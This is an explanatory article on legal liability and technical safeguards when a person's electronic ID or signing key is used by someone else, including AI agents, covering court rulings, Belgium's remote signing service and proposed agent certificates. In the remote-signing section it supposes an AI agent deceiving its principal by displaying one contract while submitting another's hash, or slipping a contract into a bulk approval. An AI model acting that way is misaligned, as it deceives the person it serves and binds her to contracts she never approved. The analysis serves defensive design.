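On the same day, the court took a stricter view in another case of deception. Justitsministeriet's *B 171* (2022), a reply by the Danish Justice Ministry to a parliamentary committee, describes how a stranger posing as a girl online pressed a man with a developmental disability for his details. The court considered the man negligent enough to be liable for the loan in principle, and he escaped liability only because he could not understand the financial consequences.

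### Credentials handed over

The closest case to Ana's is Swedish. In October 2014, a man gave his partner his BankID and its code so that she could pay his share of the household bills. She used them to borrow SEK 20,000 (about €2,200) from Svea Ekonomi without asking him. Two lower courts found that he did not have to repay the lender, because his partner had gone beyond what he had allowed. The Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen) reversed them in *T 930-21* (2021).

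It relied on a form of authority that arises from a third party's justified trust. The lender must actually trust, with good reason, that the person acting is entitled to do so. The circumstances behind that trust must be clearly connected to the principal, who must at least have realised that others might draw this conclusion. The principal can still avoid being bound by showing that the misunderstanding was not due to his carelessness.

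The man met all of these conditions when he handed over the BankID. He probably didn't expect his partner to borrow money, but this made no difference, because he had not checked how she used it. He had to pay the SEK 18,273 that the lender claimed, plus interest and nearly SEK 117,000 of its legal costs.

The court also had to consider that the lender had never heard of the partner. Agency normally involves an agent the other side knows about, and some scholars doubted that its rules could apply when someone poses as the principal. The court saw no good reason to distinguish the two situations, since in both the recipient may rely on the act binding the principal.

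Suppose Ana's agent signs a painting contract for €3,400, above her limit of €3,000. On the Swedish reasoning, the painter could probably hold her to that price. A private instruction doesn't protect a principal against someone who neither knew nor should have known about it, as long as the recipient could reasonably trust the deal. The court said this trust covers ordinary transactions, including smaller loans. For larger loans, especially to consumers, the recipient may have to make further checks. Unlike a €200,000 mortgage, Ana's painting contract looks like an ordinary transaction.

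Danish courts weigh the whole course of events instead of starting from the recipient's trust. They ask how the other person got the credential, whether the holder knew, and whether the holder did what was possible to prevent misuse. In January 2019, Højesteret ruled that two people were bound by loans after they had handed over their NemID details, one of them to a man he owed drug money. According to Justitsministeriet, a Danish appeal court ruled in January 2021 against a woman who had given her boyfriend her password, a photograph of her code card and a text-message code, and had never checked what he did with them.

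In Norway, the holder may have to pay damages even if there is no contract. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Liability for misuse of BankID* (2026), an English summary of a ruling of 17 June 2026, concerns a man who had entrusted his code device, password and identity number to his partner, who used them to take out consumer loans. He knew that she gambled and had money problems, but he did not check his own finances for a long time. The court did not decide whether the loan agreements bound him, because he had at least grossly breached his duty of care and owed the lender its full loss anyway. This lender had made the usual checks and was not to blame.

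Bärlund (2023), in *Obehörig användning av e-legitimation och avtalsbundenhet i finsk rätt*, reports that under Finnish law it is not uncommon for the rightful holder of an e-ID to be bound by a contract that someone else made by misusing it. Finland thus seems to protect holders less than Denmark, where the Justice Ministry describes liability after misuse as an exception.

### Payments follow a different rule

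EU payments law is more favourable to the holder. Under Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider's record that somebody used her card or code is not necessarily enough to prove either that she authorised it or that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation, which is to replace the directive, keeps this rule in Article 55.

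Högsta domstolen's *T 4623-21* gives the Swedish starting point: account holders do not answer for a transaction to which neither they nor anyone entitled to use the account consented. ARN, Sweden's board for consumer disputes, applied this to a woman whom fraudsters had tricked into revealing codes from her bank device. She lost SEK 150,107. Her bank argued that the transfers could not have happened without her active help, but the board replied that only her consent mattered, and she had not given it. (Careless customers may still have to bear part of an unauthorised payment themselves, and in serious cases all of it.)

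The bank's record thus helps with attribution, but the bank needs other evidence of authorisation. This rule covers only payments. If Ana's agent used her eID in Sweden both to pay a deposit and to sign the painter's contract, the bank could not rely on its own record alone to show that she authorised the payment, but Ana would have to produce evidence against the signature.

Norway has tried to reduce the difference through a new Financial Contracts Act, which took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the accounting journal Revisjon & Regnskap (2023). Kjørven, a legal scholar at the University of Oslo, explains that the Act's rules aim to treat misuse of BankID to take out a loan like misuse to empty an account. As Høyesterett summarised the bill, the financial firm would normally bear the loss, and the holder would pay at most NOK 450 if they could have discovered the misuse beforehand,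 or NOK 12,000 if they were grossly negligent. The loans in the 2026 case were too old for these limits to apply.

The ministry behind the bill argued that providers add to the risk of fraud when they give people the same procedure for paying and for making contracts. The single PIN on the Belgian card is open to a similar criticism. But the Norwegian limits cover only financial services, so they would not help a painter's customer.

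### The signed blank page

English law has a defence, older than electronic signatures, called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") for people who deny that a document bearing their signature is really theirs. It seldom succeeds. The signer has to show that the document was fundamentally different from what they believed it to be, and that they had taken reasonable care. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), an elderly widow whose glasses were broken signed what she thought was a gift of her house to her nephew. The document transferred the house to another man, who then mortgaged it. The House of Lords rejected her defence.

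The Court of Appeal applied the same tests to a blank form in *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1975). The customer had signed a finance company's form and left a car dealer to fill in the figures. The dealer entered the wrong figures, and the customer still had to repay the company on those terms. He had chosen to trust the dealer, and the finance company had seen only a completed form with his signature.

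German law reaches much the same result through its rules on powers of attorney. Under section 172 of the Civil Code, a person who gives someone a written power of attorney remains answerable to third parties who see it until that person gets the document back or declares it void. In 1963, the Federal Court of Justice extended this idea to signed blanks. Anyone who hands over a signed blank must accept the completed text as their own declaration towards a recipient in good faith. The rule applies only if the signer handed the document over. In 1975, the same court refused to apply section 172 to a power of attorney that had left its author's possession without his consent.

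Ana's card can sign only a finished text, but giving her agent the card and PIN has the same effect as signing a blank page, and is riskier. The car buyer signed one form, which could only become a car-finance agreement. Ana's agent can sign any number of documents on any subject until she takes back the card or revokes the certificate. The painter is also less likely to notice. On paper, somebody might see that the figures are in different handwriting, but a contract that the agent completed and signed looks exactly like one Ana signed herself.

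### When the other user is software

Much of this reasoning would apply to Ana. English, German and Swedish courts all attach weight to the fact that the holder chose to let somebody else use the signature, while the recipient had no way of knowing. If Ana gives her agent the PIN, she has made that choice, and it hardly helps the painter that the user is a program. A court might hesitate to say that software can have "authority", since agency law assumes that an agent is a person. But it could reach the same result by treating the agent as Ana's tool. (Software can also make contracts without any signature, which a later section covers.)

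The choice is less clear if the agent found the PIN itself, for example because another program had stored it. Ana would then look more like the Danish woman with the family tablet than like the Swedish man. A court would probably ask whether she knew that the agent could sign. Someone who installs an agent to compare painters and clicks through a permissions screen may honestly not know that it could.

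The recipient's trust may also become harder to justify. Högsta domstolen assumed that a highly secure eID is normally used only by its holder, or at least with the holder's permission. As more people let agents use their credentials, a recipient will have less reason to believe that the holder has seen the contract. A separate credential for agents would show the painter that he is dealing with software, so he could ask what it may agree to. This is an advantage because a recipient who should have noticed that the agent was exceeding its instructions can't hold the principal to the deal.

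Courts have also blamed holders for not watching the person they trusted. That criticism is harder to apply to an agent, since people use agents so that they don't have to watch. But it's easier to get a list of everything signed from software than from a partner who is hiding a gambling problem. A court might reasonably expect Ana to read such a list once a week, though probably not to approve every step.

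The argument that the holder knows best what happened to the code is only partly convincing here. Ana knows that she gave the agent access, but the operator probably knows what the agent did with it and why. She still knows more than the painter, so it may be fair for her to bear the burden of proof against him. That would be less fair in a dispute with the operator, which holds the logs.

The Nordic cases also involve a dishonest person whom the holder could in theory sue for the money. The Norwegian couple who used the shop owner's BankID were convicted of fraud. An agent that misreads a limit and signs for €3,400 has committed no crime and has no assets, so if Ana has to pay the painter, her only possible claim is against the operator.

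The reasons for protecting holders against banks don't easily apply to the painter, either. The lender in the 2020 Norwegian case could have phoned the borrower or written to his registered address, and it could spread its losses over thousands of customers. A painter working alone can also phone Ana, but one unpaid job may cost him a week's income. A large booking site that designed the signing process would be much closer to the lender's position.

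## What happens when the signing key leaves the card?

So far, Ana's signing key has stayed in the chip on her card, so nobody could use it without the card. Belgium is now moving citizens' signing keys to a central system that people access by logging in. Her login key will then give access to her signing key, and the main separation between the two keys will be a check the system makes before it signs.

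### Why Belgium is moving the key

Under the revised eIDAS regulation, the certification of a device that makes qualified signatures lasts at most five years, while a Belgian identity card lasts ten. The federal government therefore drafted a bill for a remote signing service, in which a server makes the signature at the citizen's request. It warned that from 2026 the several million cards issued before May 2021 would no longer be able to make qualified signatures. The warning appears in *Avis n° 36/2026* (4 March 2026), an opinion on the bill by Belgium's data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) that includes the government's answers to its questions.

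According to those answers, qualified certificates issued under the EU's 1999 signature directive lose that status on 21 May 2026, and signing devices recognised under the directive lose theirs a year later. The government calls the five-year limit purely administrative and says an expired certification doesn't indicate a technical weakness. A signature from a 2019 card is thus no easier to forge after the deadline, but it has a lower legal grade. Millions of older cards will no longer be able to make qualified signatures, but they can still be used to log in, because that doesn't require a certified signing device.

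The Council of Ministers first approved the bill on 19 December 2025 (news.belgium.be, *Instauration d’un service de signatures électroniques qualifiées*, 2025). It approved the bill again on 13 May 2026, after changes in response to the data protection authority and the Council of State (news.belgium.be, *Instauration d’un service de signatures électroniques qualifiées*, 2026). The bill then went to the Chamber of Representatives. On 10 June, Delcourt, Van der Donckt and colleagues proposed an amendment to delete a few superfluous words (*Projet de loi relatif à un service de signatures électroniques qualifiées*, 2026).

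So the bill was still in parliament in June, although the software was well advanced. BOSA, the federal department that runs the service with the Interior Ministry, had told developers in February to expect it from May (FTS BOSA, 2026, *Invitation to the info session*). The government plans to switch gradually to remote signing, starting in 2027.

Both press releases describe the service as an addition to card signing. The government was more candid with the authority, calling the service a complete and permanent redesign and saying that new rules might make it impossible to keep a signing certificate on the card. The government had not formally decided to drop card signatures, but the authority thought they would very probably disappear.

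### A remote signature, step by step

Suppose Ana uses the new service to sign the painter's contract on her computer.

1. She creates an account by logging in with her card and accepting the terms of use. The service checks her name in the National Register, along with an entry called "CanSign", which shows whether she may sign.
2. When she wants to sign, she logs in again with the authentication certificate on her card.
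3. The service issues a signing certificate in her name, valid for 24 hours.
4. She opens the contract in a program such as Adobe Reader and confirms that she wants to sign it. The program computes the hash and sends only that to the service.
5. A signature activation module checks that Ana has approved the signature.
6. A hardware security module loads her private key, signs the hash and deletes its copy of the key.
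7. The program on her computer receives the signature and attaches it to the contract.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without revealing them. It can't hold the keys of millions of citizens, so it encrypts each key and stores it in an outside database. Someone who copied the database would get only encrypted keys, which the government says nobody can use outside the module.

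The signature activation module is software that determines whether a key may sign. According to iTeh's *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing*, a summary of the European standard EN 419241-1, it runs in a tamper-protected environment. The module relies on signature activation data, the evidence that the signer has approved the signature. The signature activation protocol is the procedure for collecting that evidence. A signing device with such a module is called a remote signature creation device. The company Zetes operates Belgium's device for the federal government.

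With a card, the painter's software must check whether anyone has revoked Ana's certificate. The government argues that this check is unnecessary for the 24-hour certificates, because its existing rules already allow up to 24 hours for a revocation. The software then only has to confirm that the right issuer created the certificate at the relevant time. The authority suggested limiting each certificate further, to one signature or a short session.

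If someone steals Ana's card and PIN, the service has to stop the thief, because the painter will no longer see a warning. The service can refuse to use her key, but only if it learns of the theft and checks her account before signing. Belgium eID's *PC Signing Tools Release Notes* (2026) list "Always check account status" among the April 2026 fixes to the Windows signing app.

### A login can now lead to a signature

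Under the new system, the authentication key still doesn't sign the contract, but it is an official way to reach the key that does.

Checking the certificate's purpose therefore helps the painter less. If Ana's agent uses the login key to access the remote service and obtain a signature, the painter receives a qualified signature with the right kind of certificate, but he cannot tell from the signature that software logged in.

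Remote signing also changes what counts as a login-only card. An adult who declined the signing certificate, or whose card is too old to make qualified signatures, can open an account with the authentication certificate and sign remotely. If Ana lent her agent such a card believing it couldn't be used to sign, she would be wrong. Whether a credential is login-only now depends on what the service allows its holder to do. The CanSign entry could let children log in but prevent them from opening a signing account. A similar entry could block an AI agent, but only if the agent logged in under its own identity. If it used Ana's card, the service would treat it as Ana, who is allowed to sign.

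The Autorité de protection des données noticed a related gap in the draft. The draft required people to log in with the card or the federal digital wallet to create an account. It also required an identity check for each new certificate but didn't specify the method, and it didn't mention identity checks at the moment of signing. The authority assumed that all these steps needed the same level of security. The government replied that people would use the service through the card or the wallet, so it is still not entirely clear whether each signature requires a new check.

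### Two levels of sole control

Keeping the key on a server also changes how one can judge sole control. With a card, Ana holds the device herself. In its specification for remote signing services, ETSI (2024) explains that a third party now manages the key for her, so that party's procedures and systems must ensure that the key works only under her control. Sole control then depends on whether anyone can make the server sign without her.

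EN 419241-1 distinguishes two sole-control assurance levels. At the lower one, SCAL1, the signing application authenticates the signer and then allows use of the key. This gives only low confidence that the signer is in control, because the check establishes who logged in but isn't tied to a particular document.

The higher level, SCAL2, requires high confidence in the signer's control of the key, according to idthrivo's *EN 419241-1:2018*, a software vendor's comparison of its product with the standard. At this level, the activation module uses activation data to enforce that control. In a certification report on another such module, TÜV NORD explains that this data binds together the signer's authentication, the signing key and the data to be signed, which in practice is the document's hash. Ana's approval of the €2,900 contract therefore cannot be used to sign a €3,400 contract, which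 has a different hash.

At SCAL2, the approval contains the hash to be signed, so swapping the hash makes the approval invalid. This improves on the card, which signs whatever hash it receives after a correct PIN.

Services that make qualified signatures have to reach SCAL2. A 2025 EU regulation makes ETSI's specification, which follows EN 419241-1, the reference standard for managing remote signing devices. SCAL1 still matters for services that offer lower grades of signature, which would usually be enough for a painting job.

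ETSI has also simplified the identity checks for remote signing. Elfors explains in *New ETSI standard allows for remote signing with identification only* that providers used to identify a customer to issue the certificate, then authenticate the same person to make the signature. Since December 2024, one identification can cover both steps if the certificate is for one-time use and both happen in the same session, within a limited time. Elfors works for IDnow, which proposed the change, and describes it as more user-friendly but still secure.

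That seems right if the customer chose the document before being identified. If the document can still change afterwards, someone who takes over the session might be able to substitute another. Belgium's certificates last a day rather than a single session, so this exception may not cover every signature made with them.

### What could Ana's agent sign?

Suppose Ana has logged in to a remote signing service and her agent can use the open session. The agent doesn't have her activation factor (whatever she uses to approve a signature, such as a code or a confirmation on her phone).

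| What the agent has | At SCAL1 | At SCAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login session | Any document, while the service accepts the session | Nothing |
| Her session, and her approval of one contract | Any document, while the service accepts the session | Only that contract |
| Her session and her activation factor | Any document | Any document |

At SCAL1, the agent could sign at €2,900 or €3,400, or sign something unrelated to painting. A careful provider might ask Ana to log in again before each signature, but that login still wouldn't be tied to a document. At SCAL2, the agent can find the painter, negotiate the price and submit the contract's hash, but then it has to wait for Ana to authorise the signature.

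An early Mac version of the Belgian software remembered the login sessions of cards used earlier, so a session could apparently continue after the holder had removed the card.

SCAL2 protects the signer only if the agent doesn't have the activation factor. If Ana approves signatures by typing her card's PIN into a window on her computer, and the agent has stored that PIN, the agent has both the login and the activation factor. The last row of the table then applies, and she is no better protected than she would be with a Belgian card in a reader.

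The agent could also deceive her or make a mistake. If it controls her screen, it could show her the €2,900 contract while sending the service the hash of the €3,400 one. The activation module, working as designed, would bind her approval to the wrong contract. According to Belgium eID, the signing app has shown the document's hash since May 2026 and an eight-character verification code since July. These presumably help users check that two devices are handling the same request. But nobody can read a contract's price from its hash, and the program that displays the contract may also compute the code.

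A separate phone would help only if Ana could read the contract on it. The signing service can't send her the text, because it receives only the hash. She would have to get the contract to her phone some other way, for example by e-mail, and sign it from there.

The July release also added bulk signing, which creates a more ordinary problem. An agent could put the painter's contract among eleven routine forms and ask Ana to approve all twelve together. Even if the system binds her approval to every document's hash, she might approve the contract without reading it.

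### Signing from the wallet

Remote signing will soon be available well beyond Belgium's identity cards. Under eIDAS, each member state must provide a European digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity and sharing official documents. Article 5a(5)(g) requires these wallets to let every natural person make qualified signatures by default and free of charge. Governments may limit the free service to non-professional use, which would cover Ana's signature on the painting contract but perhaps not the painter's.

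Belgium's wallet is the MyGov.be app. According to FTS BOSA, people can use the app both to log in to the remote service and to sign. Biometric Update's *Belgium selects Zetes to add qualified e-signatures to MyGov wallet* reports that Zetes will host the service that generates the certificates.

If the agent runs on Ana's laptop and she approves signatures on her phone, the wallet separates the agent from the activation step better than a card reader does. Most of this advantage disappears if the agent runs on the phone and can operate other apps there. The remaining barrier would then be a code or fingerprint that only Ana can provide.

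Free signing by default also means that many people will be able to make qualified signatures without having asked to. Belgium does the opposite with its Kids-ID. Biometric Update reports that Moldova is considering letting 14-year-olds make qualified signatures without giving them full legal capacity.

### What the authority objected to

The Autorité de protection des données accepted that the Belgian system could serve its purpose, but objected that it processes more personal data than the card does. Ana can sign with her card without an online signing service. Remote signing requires an account, an internet connection, frequent new certificates and extra logs.

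The authority asked the government to consider keeping card signatures. One option was to issue five-year cards, or to let citizens choose whether they want a signing certificate. Another was to put two certificates on a ten-year card and activate the second after five years, if the chip passed a new certification. Letting citizens choose between cards would preserve a signing method that doesn't depend on a login, but Ana's login certificate could still open a remote account.

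The authority's second objection concerned the National Register number, which identifies a citizen throughout Belgian government and contains their date of birth. The number appears in the signing certificate, so Ana would send it to the painter with every signature. The authority pointed out that eIDAS allows a certificate to contain just a name or even a pseudonym, and that the issuer has already verified the signatory's identity. Organisations with a legal duty to establish the number could get it from her authentication certificate.

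The government answered that an alternative identifier would require a service to match it with the Register number, creating another central store of data. The authority was not fully convinced, since the new system already creates accounts with their own numbers. About 40,000 Belgian signing and authentication certificates had also recently ended up in a public Google log, an example of what can go wrong. The authority considered a data protection impact assessment important, but the government had not carried one out. The Register number stayed in the bill, according to the explanation for the June amendment by Delcourt and colleagues.

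The authority did approve of keeping the document away from the service. The service records each activation of the private key and keeps that record for ten years, but the record contains nothing about what was signed. This protects Ana's privacy but makes the log less useful to her as evidence. If her agent obtained a signature at 3.12 a.m., she could learn from the log that somebody activated her key then, but not whether it was for the painter's contract. She could still discover that the service had made three signatures when she remembered only two.

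### Who has to be trusted?

Remote signing has good practical advantages. It lets millions of people with older cards continue to make qualified signatures, including on phones and without a card reader. A short-lived certificate also leaves less time for misuse. For someone with an AI agent, the biggest advantage is that the server can tie each approval to one document, which the card does not do.

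In return, Ana has to trust the provider to sign only with her approval. The rules for this are fairly recent. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that when the European Commission adopted its decision on signing devices in 2016, there were no standards for devices operated by a provider. Two European standards from 2018 cover these devices.

Engineers still disagree about how much these standards prove. In February 2026, Jori Lehtinen argued on a mailing list about digital credentials that a provider can alter everything auditors would use to check that provider. Schwalm (2026), in *Utah State-Endorsed Digital Identity (SEDI) legislation*, replied that the relevant ETSI standards do not give providers such access. Lehtinen agreed about the standards but maintained that anyone with enough control of the hardware could still make those alterations.

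Schwalm is right about what providers are allowed to do, and audits and certification make abuse less likely. But Lehtinen's doubt matters in a dispute, because the painter can't tell from the signature whether the activation module worked correctly. If Ana denies having approved the contract, much of the evidence will be in the provider's records.

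## What would a login-only credential for an AI agent certify?

An agent that logs in with Ana's card looks like Ana to every service, so it needs its own credential before any service can refuse to let it sign. That credential has to certify at least which agent holds the key and whom the agent acts for.

### How far the Kids-ID analogy goes

The Kids-ID lets a website recognise a ten-year-old without giving her the means to sign a contract. A parent applies for the card and can give up the certificate, much as Ana could request a credential for her agent and cancel it once the painter has finished. The comparison also fits EU law, under which only a natural person can be a signatory.

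The Belgian ministry withholds the signing key from young children because their signatures would have no legal effect, but the reason to withhold it from an agent is that the agent's signature with a key in Ana's name could well legally bind her.

The analogy fails because a child is a legal person and an AI agent is not. A child can own things and be sued, so the name on a Kids-ID identifies someone with legal rights and duties. A certificate that names only "agent-4127" is no use to a painter with an unpaid bill. The Kids-ID chip doesn't have to name the parents, because public records identify them and the law sets out what they owe. No public record connects an agent with its principal, so the credential has to make that connection.

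A child also remains one person, whereas an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent and replace the AI model behind them overnight. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) describes agents as short-lived, self-updating and often working for many users at once, and proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity.

Finally, no single party can vouch for everything in the certificate, because the operator knows which software holds the key but only Ana knows whether that software acts for her. Current designs differ mostly in which party the booking site has to trust.

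### Three ways to equip the agent

| What the agent has | What the booking site sees | What Ana risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own login | Ana | Anything her login can do, including opening a signing account |
| Its own login certificate, linked to Ana | An agent acting for Ana | Whatever the site lets her agent do |
| A signing key | A signature | Contracts she has not read |

The easiest option is for the agent to use the person's own login, and this is already common. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a blog post for the US standards agency NIST, warns that people who share credentials with agents create "accountability gaps", especially in fields such as finance and health that need firm evidence of who did what. If Ana's agent logs in at 3.12 a.m., the site's records will show that Ana did, and she will have to prove that she didn't. She also can't stop the agent from logging in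 without blocking her own card or changing its PIN.

If the agent has its own login certificate, it appears in the records as an agent. The site can let it compare painters but ask Ana to confirm a booking, and she can cancel its certificate while keeping hers. Fisher recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and access permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

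Giving the agent a signing key in Ana's name would be like giving it a blank page with her signature. The agent can't have a qualified signing certificate in its own name, and a company's seal would identify only the operator.

### User, agent and delegation tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed academic proposal for the middle option. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. OAuth gives the app a token, a digital record of what the app may access, so you don't have to share your password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a token that describes the user, which makes "log in with Google" buttons possible.

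In Ana's case, the proposal would work like this:

1. Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, the service that vouches for her identity. It issues a user token that describes her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps some information about its abilities and limitations.
3. Ana signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
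4. The booking site checks that the three tokens belong together and that Ana signed the third.

The delegation token is a mandate, meaning a signed statement by a principal of what an agent may do, within stated limits. It would let the site see the limits that Ana gave her agent. (Showing the painter her price limit has an obvious drawback, since he can then quote €3,000.)

Her instruction is hard to translate into a token. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on its own, so they suggest that an AI model turn the instruction into precise rules about which sites, files and tools the agent may use, and that the user review them. This works well for naming the booking site but less well for "paint my flat", because, as they acknowledge, formal permission languages suit resources better than open-ended tasks. They also warn that users may miss subtle errors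 in the translation.

Ana would also need her own key to sign with, and most people who log in through Google or Facebook don't have one. The provider could sign for her, but the token would then show only what the provider recorded about her wishes. An electronic identity card would give her a signing key.

South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need for apparent authority, the rule that an agent may bind its principal through powers it reasonably seems to have. That is plausible if the relying party checks the token. But if the booking site checks it and passes on only "We accept €2,900", the painter still has to judge the agent's authority by appearances. The provider could also learn a lot about which sites Ana's agent visits. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as a more private alternative. The agent carries signed statements that a site can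 check without going through one central provider.

### Recording who acts for whom

OAuth already has a standard way to record delegation, called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent sends a server two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself, and receives a new token for the booking site. The new token names Ana in its subject field and the agent in its actor field, so the site can record that agent-4127 acted for Ana.

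The same standard allows the server to leave the actor out of the token. The standard's term for this is impersonation, because the site then can't distinguish the agent from Ana. An exchanged token therefore doesn't always show a site that it is dealing with an agent.

Even with the actor field, the server, not Ana, signs the token. The token shows that the server had a reason to believe she had consented, usually because she once clicked "allow". If she denies consenting, the painter needs the server's records. If she had signed a delegation token, he could check her signature himself.

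Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them, so a service can't tell the agent from a thief who has stolen its token. Fisher recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and protocols that require the sender to prove possession of a matching key.

A token also depends on services to enforce its limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this point and adds that permission at one boundary doesn't imply permission at the next. If Ana lets her agent read her calendar to find a free week, she hasn't also let it send the calendar to the painter.

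### Signed web requests identify the operator

Some web agents already sign their requests with HTTP message signatures, an IETF standard from 2024 (RFC 9421) that lets software sign selected parts of a web request. For agents, the request also includes the address where the operator publishes its public keys. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

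The booking site can use the signature to check that the request comes from OpenAI's agent and not from a program impersonating it. This helps sites that block unknown bots but allow customers' agents. However, the operator's key is the same whether the agent works for Ana or for her neighbour, so the signature identifies the operator, as a company's seal identifies the company, but doesn't identify the principal.

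It may not show what the agent agreed to, either. The signature may cover little more than the site's address and the time, and not the words "We accept €2,900". To connect the message to Ana, the site would still need her account login or a delegation token.

### Two drafts for agent certificates

*AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) and *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) both propose putting agents' identities into X.509 certificates, the format used on Ana's card. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. No IETF working group has adopted either, so neither is a standard. They are still useful here because they must specify details that more general proposals can leave open.

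| | Wei | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| Who stands behind the agent | A principal, either a person or an organisation | An owner organisation |
| Who vouches for the link | The principal, by signing a delegation | The issuer, after checking the request |
| Longest validity | 24 hours | 365 days (recommended maximum) |
| digitalSignature bit, for logins | Recommended | Required |
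| nonRepudiation bit, for commitments | No rule | No rule |

#### Wei: the principal's signature inside the certificate

Wei's certificate contains a delegation that the principal has signed. If Ana used it, the steps would be as follows:

1. Her software fills in a record with the agent's identifier and hers, the reason for the delegation, what the agent may do, and how long the certificate should last. It adds the time and a fresh random number.
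2. Ana's private key signs the record.
3. The issuer checks that nobody has used the random number before and that Ana may delegate these powers. It then issues the agent's certificate with her signature inside.
4. When the agent logs in, the booking site checks the issuer's signature on the certificate and Ana's signature within it. It must refuse any action that the certificate doesn't cover.

The site therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent-certificate issuer's claim that Ana agreed. A dishonest issuer couldn't forge her consent, as long as someone else certifies her own key. With a Belgian card, that would be the state's issuer.

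Wei distinguishes two modes. In "authorized" mode, the default, the agent acts under its own identity, and the site's log records the agent as the actor and Ana as the person who authorised it. The issuer fixes the agent's powers when it creates the certificate, so existing certificates don't change if Ana later reduces what her agents may do. In "representative" mode, the log records Ana as the actor and the agent only as the executor. The agent may have any power Ana can delegate, but the site must check each action against her current permissions. Her own certificate must also explicitly allow this mode.

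Suppose the agent accepts €3,400. In authorized mode, the log records that Ana's agent accepted, and in representative mode, that Ana accepted through her agent. The second entry sounds like an admission, although the software, the message and Ana's instruction are the same. Wei leaves the legal meaning of the modes to national law, so a court should be careful not to treat "representative" as a finding that the agent could bind her.

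For individual consumers, Wei advises against representative mode, which seems wise. But the same guidance says that a consumer's certificate may leave out the principal's identifier, and for low-risk operations also the signed delegation. Without them, the certificate no longer connects the agent to anyone. (The draft's technical format makes both fields mandatory, so it is unclear how software should handle a certificate without them.)

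This loosening is meant to protect privacy. Even in the stricter version, the identifier has to be a pseudonym, not a name or national number, and a separate table links it to a person. The painter would need access to that table to find Ana. But the site also needs Ana's own certificate to check her signature, and the agent normally supplies it at login. If that is a Belgian eID certificate, it contains her name and National Register number, so the pseudonym protects very little.

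Under Wei's key-usage rules, agent certificates should have the digitalSignature bit, and those used to log in over TLS must also list client authentication among their purposes. The rules do not prevent an issuer from adding nonRepudiation.

#### Sharif: an organisation behind every agent

Sharif's certificate names the organisation that owns the agent and is accountable for it. The draft's example is a purchasing agent owned by Samsung Electronics. This suits a company whose own agents buy supplies, because the owner and the principal are the same. Ana isn't an organisation, so her agent's certificate would probably name its operator, and the painter would again have to identify the principal some other way.

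The certificate also lists the agent's capabilities and gives it a trust level, which sets the most it may do:

| Level | Examples of what the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Read and monitor |
| 1 | Search, summarise and notify |
| 2 | Send messages, create and update records |
| 3 | Pay, purchase and approve orders |
| 4 | Delete data or make large payments, each time with a person's approval |

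Comparing painters is a level 1 task and paying a deposit is level 3. But an agent can accept a quotation just by sending a message, which is level 2. A site that sorts actions by their technical form could therefore let Ana's agent conclude a €2,900 contract but block it from paying a €50 deposit. The levels work only if the site classifies each message by its legal effect, which may be hard to automate.

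Sharif requires the issuer to check that the request comes from an authorised platform acting for the organisation. The issuer must also check that the listed capabilities have the right format, but not whether they make sense. So the issuer vouches for the organisation behind the agent, while the list of capabilities is largely the platform's own claim.

Sharif's draft requires the digitalSignature key-usage bit and forbids the two bits that would let an agent issue certificates or sign lists of revoked ones. It neither requires nor forbids nonRepudiation, so an issuer could follow every rule and produce either a login-only certificate or one also marked for commitments. In ETSI's classification, the first would be type C and the second type B, which may be used for signed agreements.

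The draft also defines separate purposes for authentication, signing, payment and delegation, so an issuer could list authentication alone. "Signing" means signing individual messages in a protocol for AI agents, not contracts, but a relying party might easily misread it. To make a certificate clearly login-only, either draft would also need to forbid the issuer to set the nonRepudiation bit, and relying parties would still have to check it.

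Another weakness is that both drafts mark their extensions as non-critical, so software that doesn't recognise them may ignore them. This makes the certificates easier to introduce, since existing systems can accept them. But an older booking site might let the agent in without applying the limits on what it may do, or even detecting that it is an agent.

### Which of Ana's keys should sign the delegation?

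Wei requires a signature made with the principal's private key but has no rule for which key to use when the principal has two. Ana could sign with either the login key or the signing key on her card, and the choice changes what the delegation proves.

Using Ana's login key to sign the delegation has two problems, even if the agent's credential only logs in. First, a delegation has content that Ana is supposed to agree to, and her authentication certificate isn't meant for that. Second, the booking site's trick would work again. A dishonest site could prepare a delegation to its own agent and send Ana the hash as a login challenge. Unless the login protocol adds a context string, she would appoint a stranger's agent just by logging in. That could be worse than one forged contract, because the agent could then visit other sites in her name.

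The login key on a Belgian card also probably doesn't require the PIN each time it's used. If Ana leaves her card in the reader after logging in, her agent might be able to sign its own delegation. The booking site would then have proof that somebody used her card, but little evidence that she chose to appoint an agent.

The signing key is the better choice, because its purpose is to commit Ana to a text. She should probably sign the delegation herself, even though the credential she is giving her agent can't sign. With a qualified signature, the delegation would resemble a written power of attorney, and the painter would have strong evidence that Ana appointed this agent for the tasks in the record.

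But then she has to understand what she signs. Wei's records express permissions in a technical notation. An entry such as "http:POST:/bookings/*" could let the agent submit any booking on the site at any price, which few customers would realise. The record also has room for Ana to write in ordinary language that the agent may compare quotations but not accept them. A court would probably take that sentence seriously, but the booking site's software wouldn't enforce it.

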